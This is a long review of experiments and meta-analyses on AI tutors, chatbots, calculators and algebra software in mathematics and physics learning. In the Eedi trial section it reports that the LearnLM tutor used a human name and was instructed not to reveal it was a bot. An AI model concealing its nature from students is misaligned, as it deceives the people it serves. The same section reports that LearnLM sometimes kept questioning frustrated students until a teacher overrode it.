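The best-known success for an AI tutor in physics is a Harvard trial reported in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues compared a tutor they had built with active-learning classes, in which students work on problems with help from instructors and classmates. In a crossover design, each of the 194 students took one of two lessons with the tutor and the other in class.

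Students learned significantly more with the tutor, and in less time. They also felt more engaged and motivated, which is encouraging because the more effective class in the earlier Harvard study had felt worse to students.

*Enhanced Learning Through the Integration of AI and Best Practices*, a physics conference talk by Miller and Kestin, reports learning gains "approaching a standard deviation". It describes the same comparison in an introductory physics course, so it may well be about the same trial and shouldn't count as a replication.

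This result is impressive because the comparison group used active learning, which is much harder to beat than a textbook or no help at all. The students with the tutor also spent less time, so extra time can't explain the gain.

The AI's contribution is harder to determine. The researchers designed the tutor around the same teaching principles as the class, but students using it also worked alone and at their own pace, without waiting for the slowest group. Self-paced written lessons with good fixed feedback might have given some of the same benefit, but the trial had no group that used them. It also had no group with an ordinary chatbot, so we can't tell whether holding back solutions mattered.

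The trial also does not show that tutors could replace classes. Two lessons are too few to show whether students would keep working seriously with a chatbot after the novelty wore off, or what they would lose by seldom arguing about physics with each other. The talk describes using AI to introduce concepts, which would leave class time for harder problems. Kestin and colleagues call their findings a compelling case for broad adoption, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from two lessons in one course at a highly selective university.

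### A model and human tutors in British mathematics lessons

The Eedi trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. The platform offered help whenever a student got the first question on a topic wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get a written hint about their mistake. The other 74 chatted with either a human teacher or LearnLM, chosen at random for each chat.

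A human teacher checked every message that LearnLM drafted and could change it before the student saw it. The teachers sent 74% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. When they reviewed their edits afterwards, they found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

After getting help, the student tried the same question again. If she got it wrong, she had two tries at a new question on the same topic before moving on to the next topic. The last row of the table shows how often pure guessing would succeed.

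| Help | Same question again | Any later question on the topic | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65% | 87% | 56% |
| Human tutor | 91% | 95% | 61% |
| LearnLM, checked by a teacher | 93% | 95% | 66% |
| Guessing | 33% | 67% | 25% |

In the first column, tutoring beats hints by more than 25 points, but the tutored students had just spent several minutes discussing that very question. On the next topic, where they had not yet had help, the lead over hints falls to 10 points for LearnLM and about 5 for the human tutors. These gains are still worthwhile, and the researchers are almost certain that LearnLM's lead over hints is real. They measured it on the next question in the sequence, though, so the result shows little about retention.

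LearnLM's lead over the human tutors is less certain. The estimate is 5.5 points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Three of the five teachers interviewed said they had learned new ways of teaching from LearnLM's drafts. If they used these in their own chats, the trial may understate the difference. Each student also got a mixture of both kinds of tutor, so the trial did not measure the effect of a term with only one kind.

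The students also had reason to think that a person was reading their messages. The model had a human name and instructions not to reveal that it was a bot, although the consent process had explained that tutors might use AI. A teenager may be less willing to type "just tell me" to a teacher than to a chatbot. The trial's results therefore apply to a model supervised by a teacher, and an unsupervised version might do worse.

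A later trial by the same Google team was closer to ordinary teaching. As Contractor and Reyes summarize it, the team randomly assigned 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone either to use Google's Gemini chatbot in half of each week's lessons or to continue as before. The Gemini classes used its tutoring mode, Guided Learning. After eight weeks, they scored 0.26 SD higher on an unassisted test, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. With 1,423 students in the analysis, this trial is better evidence on lasting learning than the British one. But the lessons changed along with the software, and the other classes got no new resource.

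### Hints printed on paper in a Chinese school

Students can get hints from a language model on paper instead of in a chat window. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes two five-week experiments with grade-10 physics students at a high school in southwest China that didn't allow smart devices in class. The researchers scanned students' homework mistakes, had language models write feedback, and printed it.

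In the first experiment, students again received the problems they had missed, two and seven days later. One group received three booklets containing the problems, AI-written hints, and the workbook's answers. They were told to try each problem, read the hint and try again, and only then look at the answer. Another group got the problems and answers without the hints, and a control group got nothing extra. This is close to an ideal test of what hints add, because both groups with booklets attempted the same problems and could eventually see the same answers.

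On the final exam, the students with hints scored 0.21 SD higher than the control group and the students with answers only scored 0.05 SD higher, but neither difference was significant. With only 121 students in the analysis, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The researchers then looked separately at the top, middle and bottom thirds of students. In the bottom third, hints raised scores by 0.67 SD, a result they emphasize, but answers alone raised scores by 0.74 SD. The weakest students therefore seem to have benefited from retrying problems they had gotten wrong, with or without AI. In the middle third, students given hints scored about the same as the control group, while students given only answers scored 0.54 SD below it. That favors the hints, but the answers-only result is based on ten students, compared with 17 in the control group.

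In the second experiment, students could ask for help by marking problems they found difficult, and they received feedback the next day. Some students could choose between hints, explanations of a concept and extra practice problems, while the system chose for the others. Fewer than half of the students in either group used the service. Average exam scores were 0.03 SD higher than the control group's when students chose and 0.11 SD higher when the system chose, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

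This time the strongest third benefited, by 0.38 SD when they could choose their own help. Dai and colleagues suggest that weak students need a routine to follow, while strong students know what to ask for. That is plausible, but the researchers estimated 12 subgroup effects on exam scores across the two experiments. Three were significant, more than chance would usually produce, though each came from a few dozen students at one school.

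The questionnaire results give reason for caution about extra support of any kind. In the first experiment, the strongest students rated their planning and checking of their work lower after five weeks of booklets, by 0.48 SD with hints and 0.97 SD with answers only. In the second, students who chose their own help rated their independence 0.27 SD lower than the control group did, and the drop was largest among the weakest students. These are self-ratings, so some students may just have become more aware of how often they needed help.

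### The same worked example with and without a chatbot

Kestin and colleagues changed the whole lesson at once. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics*, Hahn, Falkenberg and colleagues (2026) instead gave students at Göttingen the same worked example either as a PDF or through a chatbot, which makes the study one of the cleanest tests of what conversation adds.

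The topic was Gauss's law, by which the electric flux through a closed surface (the field times the area it passes through) equals the charge inside divided by a constant, ε₀. The example is to find the field outside a hollow sphere with charge Q. The sphere looks the same from every direction, so the field has the same strength E at every point at distance r from the center. An imaginary sphere of radius r has area 4πr², so E × 4πr² = Q/ε₀, which gives E = Q/(4πε₀r²). The algebra takes one line, and the difficulty is in seeing why the field must be equally strong all over the imaginary sphere.

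Both versions prompted students to explain such points in their own words. Students with the PDF answered alone. The chatbot went through the same solution in stages, replied to each student's explanation and asked follow-up questions, such as what would happen if the symmetry were missing. Other students got only the lecture notes. The researchers randomly assigned nine recitation groups, with 86 students in total, to the three kinds of material, and all the students used their material to work on a new problem.

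| Material | Test before | Test after | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot version | 58% | 74% | 72% |
| PDF version | 66% | 72% | 81% |
| Lecture notes | 59% | 67% | 65% |

The chatbot group improved by 16 points, compared with 6 for the PDF group and 8 for the notes group. Differences this large could arise by chance (p = 0.07), and the real uncertainty is greater because the analysis did not account for the recitation groups. The PDF group also had less room to improve because it started higher. The trial seems too small to distinguish a substantial benefit from none.

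Only 57 of the students have scores from four weeks later. The PDF group did significantly better than the lecture-notes group, but its returning students had also been ahead at the start. The PDF group's lead over the chatbot group was not significant. These results give no sign that conversation made the learning last longer, but they are too weak to rule it out.

For a homework problem on Ampère's law, a similar rule for magnetic fields, the researchers then gave students a new worked example as both a PDF and a chatbot and let them choose which to use. Among the 46 students from the experiment who answered, 62% to 71% of each group used only the PDF, and at most 8% used only the chatbot. None of the 16 who had learned with the chatbot earlier used only the chatbot this time, although that group had rated its material easier to use than the lecture-notes group had rated its own.

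Hahn and colleagues suggest that students with a graded problem to finish preferred to see the whole solution at once, while the chatbot kept stopping to ask questions. The questions may help students learn, but they take time. Students who worried that AI would weaken their ability to solve problems independently were no less likely to choose the chatbot. The PDF also contained questions, so students who chose it weren't necessarily avoiding thought. Still, their choices suggest that many students won't use a tutor that makes them work when something quicker is available.

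### Training the student instead of the model

A teacher can also leave the chatbot unrestricted and train students to use it. In *Beyond Access*, the study of a summer statistics course at the University of Tehran, one group practiced without a model and two used GPT-4o mini. One of those two also got a short training session, weekly reminders and six rules, such as asking for reasoning before answers, taking one hint at a time and checking what the model writes.

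The training changed behavior a little. Three people rated the chats and found that the trained students followed 3.2 of the six rules on average, while the others followed 2.4. On the fourth quiz, taken without help, students in the guided group scored 73%, compared with 57% for those with unrestricted access and 50% for those with no model. On the final exam two weeks later, the guided group scored 70% and the other two groups each scored 56%.

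These apparently large gains come from comparing groups that the researchers had changed after reading the chats. They moved two untrained students who had used the model well into the guided group, and two trained students who hadn't into the unrestricted group. They did this before looking at the scores, but an untrained student who asks for one hint at a time is probably careful in other ways too, and would raise the guided group's average even if the training did nothing.

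The study also began without random assignment, and the analysis covers only 37 of the 50 students who started the comparison. The differences on the final exam were not significant. At most, the study shows that students who used the model carefully did well.

Randomized trials of advice on how to use a language model have had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes summarize one in which 572 students in Nottingham learned Esperanto. Brief written guidance on using ChatGPT for learning led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores. In another trial, 95 undergraduates reviewed construction engineering. Those who followed a structured set of prompts scored 0.86 SD higher than those who had only the lecture slides, while those who used the model as they liked gained 0.09 SD. The results may differ because following a set of prompts takes less willpower than applying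 general advice, because the engineering trial was small, or because the subjects were different.

### Whether to hold back the answer

A trial by Fischer and colleagues seems to contradict the idea that a tutor teaches more when it restricts help so that students do the work. In the trial, 334 university students in Berlin studied two excerpts from a microeconomics textbook. Some had a GPT-4 tutor throughout, some got the tutor only after ten minutes of reading alone, and some had only the textbook. On a 25-question exam without help, unrestricted access raised scores by 0.34 SD, while restricted access raised them by 0.13 SD, which was not significant.

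However, the restriction was on time with the tutor, not on whether it gave answers. The students with restricted access read alone for ten minutes and had less time with the tutor, so the result is a reason not to delay explanations of a difficult text. The 0.21 SD gap between the two groups with a tutor could also be due to chance. If the three groups were about equally large, chance could plausibly produce gaps of up to roughly 0.26 SD.

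Reading alone may also give a tutor less to respond to than attempting a problem does. A student who tries the shaft problem and gets 3,200 newtons has a mistake the tutor can work on, while a student who has read about supply and demand for ten minutes may not have a question yet. These students were studying a text, so they also had less to copy than students with a page of exercises.

A trial in Munich tested withholding solutions more directly, though in programming. Introductory students did a 90-minute exercise with a guided tutor called Iris, with ordinary ChatGPT or with no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but neither scored higher than the students without AI on a supervised test of knowledge (the differences were −0.07 SD for Iris and −0.01 SD for ChatGPT). Withholding solutions did not improve learning here, and ChatGPT caused no loss for it to prevent. In Turkey,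 where students practiced several times and copied a great deal, withholding solutions seems to have prevented a loss of nearly 0.2 SD. It probably matters most where students would otherwise copy, and they may have less reason to copy in a single laboratory session than in a term of graded homework.

Withholding answers can also frustrate students. Teachers in the British trial saw that LearnLM sometimes kept asking questions after a student had understood or lost patience. One teacher described students who became so frustrated that they "lost complete interest in the question", and said that she then overrode the model. Adjusting the pace in this way accounted for 44% of teachers' changes to LearnLM's drafts. A student working alone has no teacher to do this for her, and if the tutor won't stop asking questions, she can paste the problem into a chatbot that will answer it.

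## Handing over routine work to free time for other work

If a student has a chatbot do routine algebra that would have taken her an hour, and spends that hour on physics she finds difficult, she may learn more than a classmate who does all the algebra by hand. This is a serious objection to the fifth premise, that nothing else learners do makes up for what they skip.

Handing over routine work helps a student learn only if the work isn't what she is trying to learn and she spends the saved time on the subject. Whether a task is routine depends on what the student is studying. If radioactive atoms decay at a rate λ, their average lifetime is the integral of λt·e^(−λt) from t = 0 onwards, which students can solve by integration by parts to get 1/λ. In a calculus course, the exercise exists to teach integration by parts, so a student who lets software do it doesn't learn the technique. A nuclear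 physics student who learned integration a year ago can let software do it and think about the result. For atoms with a half-life of 10 minutes, the average lifetime is 14.4 minutes. She may wonder why it is longer than the half-life, and realize that the few atoms that survive for an hour or more pull the average up. If she stops working once she has 1/λ, she saves time but learns no more about decay.

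### What calculators did to arithmetic

Researchers have studied pocket calculators longer than any other aid of this kind. Hembree and Dessart combined 79 studies in a 1986 meta-analysis, and Ellington combined 54 others in 2003. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018), a review for English schools, compares their results. The table shows how much better students did when they had used calculators in lessons, with the number of studies in brackets.

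| Outcome | Hembree and Dessart | Ellington |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, test without calculators | +0.14 SD (57) | −0.02 SD (14) |
| Calculation, test with calculators | +0.64 SD (29) | +0.32 SD (19) |
| Problem solving | +0.20 SD (33) | +0.22 SD (12) |

Students who were used to calculators did clearly better on tests that allowed them, but those tests measured assisted performance. On unassisted tests, Hembree and Dessart found a small gain and Ellington found practically no difference. So on average, students who used calculators in class could still do arithmetic without them. By contrast, the GPT Base students in Turkey did worse than the textbook group when tested without the tool.

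Most of the studies in Ellington's meta-analysis tested students right after the lessons, and too few tested them later to show whether they retained as much. Results also varied a good deal between studies, for reasons the analysis couldn't fully explain.

Hembree and Dessart found one exception, in fourth grade, when pupils are nine or ten. On tests taken without calculators, pupils who had used them scored 0.15 SD lower than those who had not, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. The figure comes from only seven studies, but it makes sense if many of these pupils were still learning the arithmetic that the calculator did for them.

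Some weaker evidence supports this. In the 2007 round of TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, pupils of about this age did worse in countries that let them use calculators freely than in countries that restricted or banned them. Among pupils four school years ahead, those in countries with free use did better than those in countries with a ban. Countries differ in many other ways that could explain these results. A long-running English study of primary schools found lower attainment both among pupils who rarely used calculators and among those who used them on most days. Hodgen and colleagues conclude that primary pupils should use calculators, but not every day, and that secondary pupils should have freer access.

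The most encouraging case is the Calculator-Aware Number project, in which English primary schools gave pupils calculators from an early age. Teachers also taught mental methods explicitly, such as "smashing up" numbers into convenient parts, and expected pupils to decide for themselves when to use a calculator. In a 1998 follow-up, Ruthven found that these pupils understood arithmetic better, did it more fluently and used calculators less often than pupils from other schools. The project changed the whole teaching of number, so these results can't be credited to the calculators alone. Still, it shows that children can have access to an aid for years without coming to depend on it, if teachers also teach them the alternatives.

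One of those alternatives is estimating, which takes judgment. In an example from the Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators*, a pupil has to multiply 4271.3 by 289.6. This is too hard to do in her head, so she uses a calculator, but she should know before she starts that the answer is roughly 4,000 × 300, or 1.2 million. If the display then shows about 123,000, she can tell that she pressed a wrong key.

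### Software that does algebra

A computer algebra system manipulates formulas the way a calculator manipulates numbers, so it can take over much of the routine work in a calculus course. In a standard problem, a student makes an open box by cutting equal squares from the corners of a 16 by 10 centimeter sheet of card and folding up the sides. She has to find the size of square that gives the largest volume. If the squares have side x, the volume is x(16 − 2x)(10 − 2x). She differentiates this, sets the result equal to zero and solves a quadratic equation, which gives x = 2 and x = 20/3. Two cuts of 20/3 centimeters don't fit into a side of 10 centimeters, so the answer is 2 centimeters.

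With a computer algebra system, she still has to write the formula for the volume and reject 20/3, but the software does the rest in a second. She could use the time she saves to try some square sheets, which she couldn't do if one quadratic took the whole lesson. The best cuts for sheets with sides of 12, 30 and 60 centimeters are 2, 5 and 10 centimeters, always a sixth of the side. She may then see why the fraction stays the same. Doubling every length of a sheet and its box only changes the scale, so the best cut doubles too.

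Heid (1988) tested this idea in *Resequencing Skills and Concepts in Applied Calculus*. For the first 12 weeks, two college classes totaling 39 students studied the concepts of calculus while computer programs did the routine manipulations. The students practiced the skills themselves only in the last three weeks. They understood the concepts better than a class of 100 students who had practiced skills for all 15 weeks, and did almost as well on a final exam of routine skills.

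This is the best evidence here that students can benefit from handing over routine mathematics. But the classes were small, and only a few were compared, so differences in the teaching or the students could have affected the results. The students also eventually learned the routine skills, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have done without them. The course filled the time they saved with calculus, so they didn't have to decide how to use it.

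Students who practice skills less may also retain less of them. *Retention of Concepts and Skills in Traditional and Reformed Applied Calculus* (Garner and Garner, 2001) compared students some time after they had taken either a traditional calculus course or a "reform" course, which spent less effort on memorizing and manipulating symbols. The two groups did about equally well overall, but the reform students had retained concepts better, so they had presumably retained somewhat less of the routine skill.

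The larger reviews are harder to interpret. Drijvers (2016), in *Evidence for Benefit?*, cites a meta-analysis by Tokpah in which computer algebra systems raised achievement by an average of 0.38 SD across 102 effect sizes. Drijvers doesn't report whether students had the software during the tests, and the calculator studies found a clear gain or almost none depending on this. The reviews he compares found average gains of 0.15 to 0.28 SD for digital tools in general. One also found that larger studies had smaller effects, and that the effects had not grown as software improved.

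Drijvers also describes a trial in which he and his colleagues gave eighth-graders online algebra modules. The trial had 842 students, and each teacher taught one class with the modules and one without. The students with the modules did no better on paper tests, and by the last test they had fallen further behind. This may be because their practice on screen didn't carry over to paper.

### How a language model differs from a calculator

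To use a calculator on the box problem, a student must first decide what to calculate, and to use a computer algebra system she needs a formula. But she can give a language model the problem exactly as the teacher wrote it, and the model will choose the method, write the formula for the volume, differentiate it, solve the equation, reject 20/3 and explain why. The calculator research is therefore of little use in predicting what happens to a student who pastes in the whole problem, because she has handed over the parts that calculator users still did themselves.

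A student can also use a model like a computer algebra system, writing the formula herself and asking only for the derivative. Research on calculators and algebra software is a fair guide to this kind of use. But unlike a calculator, a chatbot can also set up the problem for her if she tires of it and sends one more message, and the chess students found that kind of help hard to resist.

A model's work is also harder to check than a calculator's. A rough estimate is enough to catch a slip on a calculator, but to check whether the volume should contain 16 − 2x or 16 − x, the student has to picture a square coming off both ends of the sheet, which is the skill she needs to learn from the problem. Current models rarely get this wrong, so the greater danger is that she will never have to picture the sheet.

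In most of the calculator studies, students used calculators in lessons, where a teacher could fill the time saved with more mathematics. At home, students decide for themselves how to use that time. If the Chinese students who used AI, or the college students on ALEKS, spent it on other work in the subject, it wasn't enough to make up for the loss. Extra practice problems would have been an obvious use of the time, but most of the Virginia Tech physics students admitted that they asked chatbots for them too rarely.

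### An experiment that held study time fixed

Contractor and Reyes wanted to know what happens when AI can't shorten the time students spend studying. In spring 2025, they brought 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont into computer labs. They randomly assigned each student to blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing, topics most students knew little about. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about their topic and write an essay of about 500 words. They all got a short introductory text and could search the web. Students in randomly chosen labs could also use AI and had a ChatGPT account open on the screen.

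Everyone then took a five-question test without help. About a week later they came back, not knowing there would be another test. They answered ten more questions and wrote a second essay, again without help.

Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) above the control group's 56.3% on the first test. A week later they scored 3.9 points (0.21 SD) above the control group's 50%, but this lead could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.068). Their second essays were also better, by 0.24 SD, with similar uncertainty (p = 0.083). Only about 70% of the students who could use AI did so, so the effect on those who used it was probably larger.

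Students who had been allowed AI were more likely to use forbidden resources during the first test, perhaps because ChatGPT was still open in another tab. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this cheating accounts for about a fifth of the gain on that test. When they leave out everyone who admitted to it, the gain falls to 0.15 SD. On the test a week later, nobody admitted to cheating and the proctors saw none, so cheating is less likely to have inflated that result, though the result is less certain.

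The control group spent 53% of their time writing. Students with access to AI spent about 5 percentage points less on writing and about 4 points more on reading and searching. In a 35-minute session, that shift comes to less than two minutes. It resembles the reallocation described in the objection, but the extra reading seems unlikely to have produced the whole gain. ChatGPT's explanations probably helped more, since students most often asked it to explain concepts.

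A research assistant read the conversations and sorted the students by how they had used ChatGPT. The table compares each group with the control group, in standard deviations.

| Use of ChatGPT | Students | First test | First essay, with AI | Test a week later | Essay a week later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To explain or give feedback | 46 | +0.34 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| To explain and to write | 20 | +0.58 | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
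| Only to write for them | 7 | +0.29 | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

The students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in by far the best essays but had no advantage on a test a week later. This fits the worry that skipping effort impairs learning, but the group had only seven students, and their result on that test could plausibly be anything from a loss of one SD to a gain of half an SD. When Contractor and Reyes had a language model sort the same conversations, it put 18 students in this group instead of seven. Students also chose how to use ChatGPT, so those who delegated the essay may have cared less about the topic.

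The middle row fits the objection better. Those 20 students let ChatGPT do some of the writing but also asked it to explain things, and they did at least as well a week later as the students who only asked for explanations. The students who only delegated spent about a third less time reading and searching than those who used ChatGPT for explanations, and finished sooner. Handing over the writing may therefore have done little harm to students who kept studying.

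### Whether this applies to mathematics

Most students in the experiment used nearly all of the 35 minutes, because there was little else to do in the lab. Contractor and Reyes stress that students doing ordinary coursework can stop when the essay is finished, and that the experiment's results don't mean that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

Equal time does not seem to be enough in mathematics, however. In the Turkish trial, students with GPT Base had as much time as students with textbooks and still did worse on the exam. The trials differ in many ways, such as the students' ages and prior knowledge, and GPT Base was often wrong. But the students also handed over different work. At Middlebury, they were trying to learn about a topic, and most of what they needed was in the reading. The essay was mainly a way to use what they had read. The Turkish students were trying to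 learn to solve problems, and they were supposed to learn this by solving the practice problems.

Students who had spent less time writing in the first Middlebury session wrote better essays a week later because they knew more about carbon capture. This doesn't contradict the point above, because undergraduates have been writing essays for years, and two minutes more or less would hardly change how well they do it. A student who has never set up a box problem has no such skill to rely on.

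Reading can also replace some problem solving in mathematics, as it did when Sweller and Cooper's algebra students alternated between studying worked examples and solving equations. A beginner who asks a chatbot to solve one box problem follows much the same plan, and makes good use of the chatbot, if she then solves the next one alone.

A student who can already set up the problem can most safely hand over the routine algebra, as in Heid's course. A teacher can make the student more likely to use the saved time well by changing the assignment, for example by asking for the best cut from one sheet and also how the best cut depends on the sheet's shape.

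But students may need routine skills later, even if they don't need them for the current topic. The Education Endowment Foundation warns that pupils who can't recall number facts quickly may have difficulty with harder mathematics. Similarly, when a physics lecturer differentiates twice in one line as a step in an argument, a student who has always let software differentiate for her may still be working out the first derivative.

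## What the experiments show when averaged

Contractor and Reyes found that ChatGPT helped undergraduates learn about topics like carbon capture, while Bastani and colleagues found that a chatbot lowered Turkish students' mathematics marks. People on either side can therefore cite a trial that supports their view. A meta-analysis makes this selective citation harder because it averages every study that meets fixed criteria. The average effects of AI on learning are mostly positive, although some of the best-known studies found harm.

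### Thirty-seven studies of mathematics

The most up-to-date average for mathematics comes from *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), a "living" meta-analysis whose team searches for new studies and publishes a new version every two months. The sixth version, from November 2026, covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants, from preschoolers to adults. Those who learned with generative AI did 0.52 standard deviations better than those who learned without it (95% interval 0.32 to 0.72), which would move an average student to about the 70th percentile.

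The estimate in the previous version was 0.57. The team then added five studies and removed two, one because they had misclassified its control group and the other because its data came from another group's paper without acknowledgment.

The benefit depended a good deal on what the AI was added to:

| Role of the AI | Studies | Average effect (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement (both groups had a teacher) | 27 | +0.68 | 0.46 to 0.89 |
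| Standalone (neither group had a teacher) | 8 | +0.21 | −0.11 to 0.55 |
| Replacement (only the group without AI had a teacher) | 4 | +0.09 | −0.35 to 0.52 |

Two studies appear in two rows. A student doing homework with a chatbot is probably closest to the standalone case, where the average benefit is much smaller and could be zero. Effects were also smaller when students worked individually (0.41) than when they worked in groups (1.08) or as a whole class led by a teacher (0.92).

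Studies with longer use found larger effects. The estimate is 0.39 SD for one hour of total use and rises by 0.14 with each doubling, so it would be 0.67 for four hours and 0.95 for sixteen. It is hard to believe that sixteen hours with a chatbot teach this much, because a meta-analysis of human tutoring cited by Contractor and Reyes found an average gain of 0.29 SD. Nobody randomly assigned the number of hours, and longer studies may differ in other ways, such as having more help from teachers. Strohmaier and colleagues analyzed each feature separately, so they can't separate the effect of longer use from the effects of these other differences.

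The interval from 0.32 to 0.72 is for the average effect, and the effect in a particular class could fall outside it. By a rough calculation from the spread that Strohmaier and colleagues report, the true effect in a new comparison could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.6 SD to a gain of 1.7 SD.

Most of the 37 studies also tested something other than a student alone with an ordinary chatbot. In 30, researchers modified the AI or its output to improve the mathematics or the teaching. In nine, teachers or researchers used AI to prepare lessons or materials. The 37 do not include the large studies of homework in China and on ALEKS, because those observed what students chose to do.

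Strohmaier and colleagues include the Turkish trial, but its finding of harm is not visible in their result. They combined 24 effects from the trial, covering both chatbots, into a single result of +0.03 SD. Contractor and Reyes list the same trial as −0.19 SD for GPT Base and −0.01 SD for GPT Tutor. These two figures average −0.10 SD, not +0.03, so the two teams must also have calculated the effects differently.

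### Whether students had the AI during the test

Strohmaier and colleagues required each study to measure mathematics performance, but their stated criteria don't require students to take the test without AI. None of the 13 study features they compared records whether students had AI during the test. Some of the 0.52 may therefore reflect performance with AI help, and the published figures don't show how much.

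Research on programming suggests that this could matter a lot. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined ten studies in which 1,069 students learned to program with or without AI and then took an exam. On average, the students with AI did 0.14 SD better, which was not statistically significant. The researchers then separated the studies by the rules of the exam:

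| Exam | Studies | Average effect (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI allowed | 3 | +0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| AI not allowed | 7 | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |

Whether students could use AI on the exam accounted for about 45% of the variation between studies. The programming language, the kind of AI tool, the length of the study, the students' level and random assignment accounted for none of it. The results of the seven studies with unassisted exams are compatible with a moderate gain or a moderate loss, so they don't show that AI has no effect on learning to program. The average effect of 0.14 across all the studies mixes learning with assisted performance.

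### Fourteen trials with unassisted tests

The review by Contractor and Reyes avoids this problem. They included only randomized trials that had at least 50 students, a control group without AI and a test without AI. Across 14 trials, students with AI did 0.19 SD better (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). That is a respectable gain for education, since Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomized trials of all kinds of educational programs in which the median effect was 0.10 SD.

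But only three of the 14 trials taught mathematics or physics. The Turkish trial found the loss with GPT Base and no effect with GPT Tutor. The trial of Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone found a gain of 0.26 SD. The Chinese physics trials with AI feedback found gains of 0.03 to 0.21 SD, none of them significant. Counting each trial once, the three average about 0.1 SD, but three trials are too few to show whether the real average differs from zero. The other eleven taught medicine, dentistry, programming, languages, economics or engineering. Some of the largest gains came from dental students learning drilling and radiation biology, which are unlike the ladder problem.

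The criteria also excluded trials on both sides of the argument. The Harvard physics trial, whose results favored an AI tutor, is missing because it compared the tutor with active learning rather than with a control group that simply had no AI. The American fraction experiments, which found harm, are missing because the participants were adults recruited online.

### Why the results differ

Each effect size compares AI with whatever the control group did, which differed considerably between two of the medical trials. At Wuhan University, dental students practiced a procedure with instructional videos, and those who also had ChatGPT scored 0.67 SD higher on a skill test. At Sun Yat-sen University, some medical interns got two weeks of teaching with ChatGPT, while others got ordinary bedside teaching with the same cases and instructors. Their exam scores were almost the same (−0.07 SD), but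 nearly everyone scored close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference.

The Wuhan trial measures what ChatGPT adds to videos, while the other trial compares it with a good teacher. Lawson and colleagues warn about this difference in comparison conditions, which probably made some guided tutors in mathematics look better than others.

How a study has students use the AI also matters. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave everyone the same tool but steered some learners towards doing more of the thinking. In four of them, the steered learners did better on a later test. The gain was 0.18 SD in Turkey, where GPT Tutor was instructed to withhold answers, and 0.13 to 0.14 SD in a study that required secondary-school students to take notes. Written guidance raised scores by 0.22 SD in one trial, and a structured sequence of prompts raised them by 0.78 SD in the small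 engineering trial. In the other two experiments, a guided programming tutor and written advice for students of Esperanto made no significant difference.

These comparisons are more useful than the overall average because both sides use the same AI. They suggest that how students use a model can easily change the result by 0.2 SD, about the size of the average benefit.

The length of a study can shift its result in either direction. In an experiment of a few minutes, students have little chance to develop a habit of copying or to learn how to use the tool well. After several weeks, the novelty has worn off. Researchers also can't see from a fixed session what students would do with the time they save.

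Only three of the 37 mathematics studies tested students after a delay, and their average effect was 0.72 SD (interval 0.22 to 1.22). In a programming trial with children and teenagers, those who had used AI did no better than the others straight away (−0.05 SD) but 0.41 SD better a week later, though the evidence for the later gain was marginal. Students who used Alcock's e-Proofs forgot more over two weeks than students without them. An effect measured straight away may therefore grow, shrink or stay the same over time.

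### Small studies and missing results

The smaller a mathematics study was, the larger the effect it tended to find. This table groups the 37 studies by size and takes the simple average of the results that Strohmaier and colleagues list for them:

| Participants | Studies | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 23 | +0.71 |
| 100 to 199 | 9 | +0.38 |
| 200 or more | 5 | +0.20 |

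The five largest studies have more than half of all the participants but limited influence on the overall estimate. Their effects range from 0.00 to 0.46, and the effect in the largest, which had 1,628 pupils, was 0.15. When effects vary this much, the standard method treats each study as one example of what AI can do, so a large study counts for only a little more than a small one. By a rough calculation, the largest study has less than twice the weight of a study with 60 pupils.

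Publication bias could produce this pattern. Suppose AI really improves learning by 0.2 SD, and many teams each test it with two groups of 30. With groups that small, a gain must be at least about 0.5 SD to be statistically significant, and roughly one team in eight would find a gain that large by luck. If journals accepted only those papers, every published effect would be at least about 0.5 SD, and even a careful average of the published studies would be more than twice the true effect. Large studies are less prone to this bias because they can reliably detect a gain of 0.2 SD.

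The pattern could also arise without publication bias. Ten of the 23 smallest studies were of preschool or primary pupils, often with a teacher closely involved, and such lessons may really work better. Strohmaier and colleagues tested for publication bias and found weak evidence against it. Their corrected estimate is 0.50 SD, but its interval runs from 0.00 to 0.72.

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* covered subjects beyond mathematics and found more publication bias. It combined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 earlier meta-analyses of AI in education. Correcting for the bias cut the average effect to about a third of its uncorrected size, 0.20 SD (95% interval 0.00 to 0.32). The predicted effect in a new study ranges from a loss of 1.5 SD to a gain of 1.9 SD.

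Correcting for publication bias can change an estimate even more. The preprint *Evidence of Impact and Interpretational Limits of Generative AI in STEM education* reported a gain of 0.74 SD from 33 studies, with signs of possible publication bias. According to Strohmaier and colleagues, the estimate in the published version is only 0.08 SD after correction for that bias.

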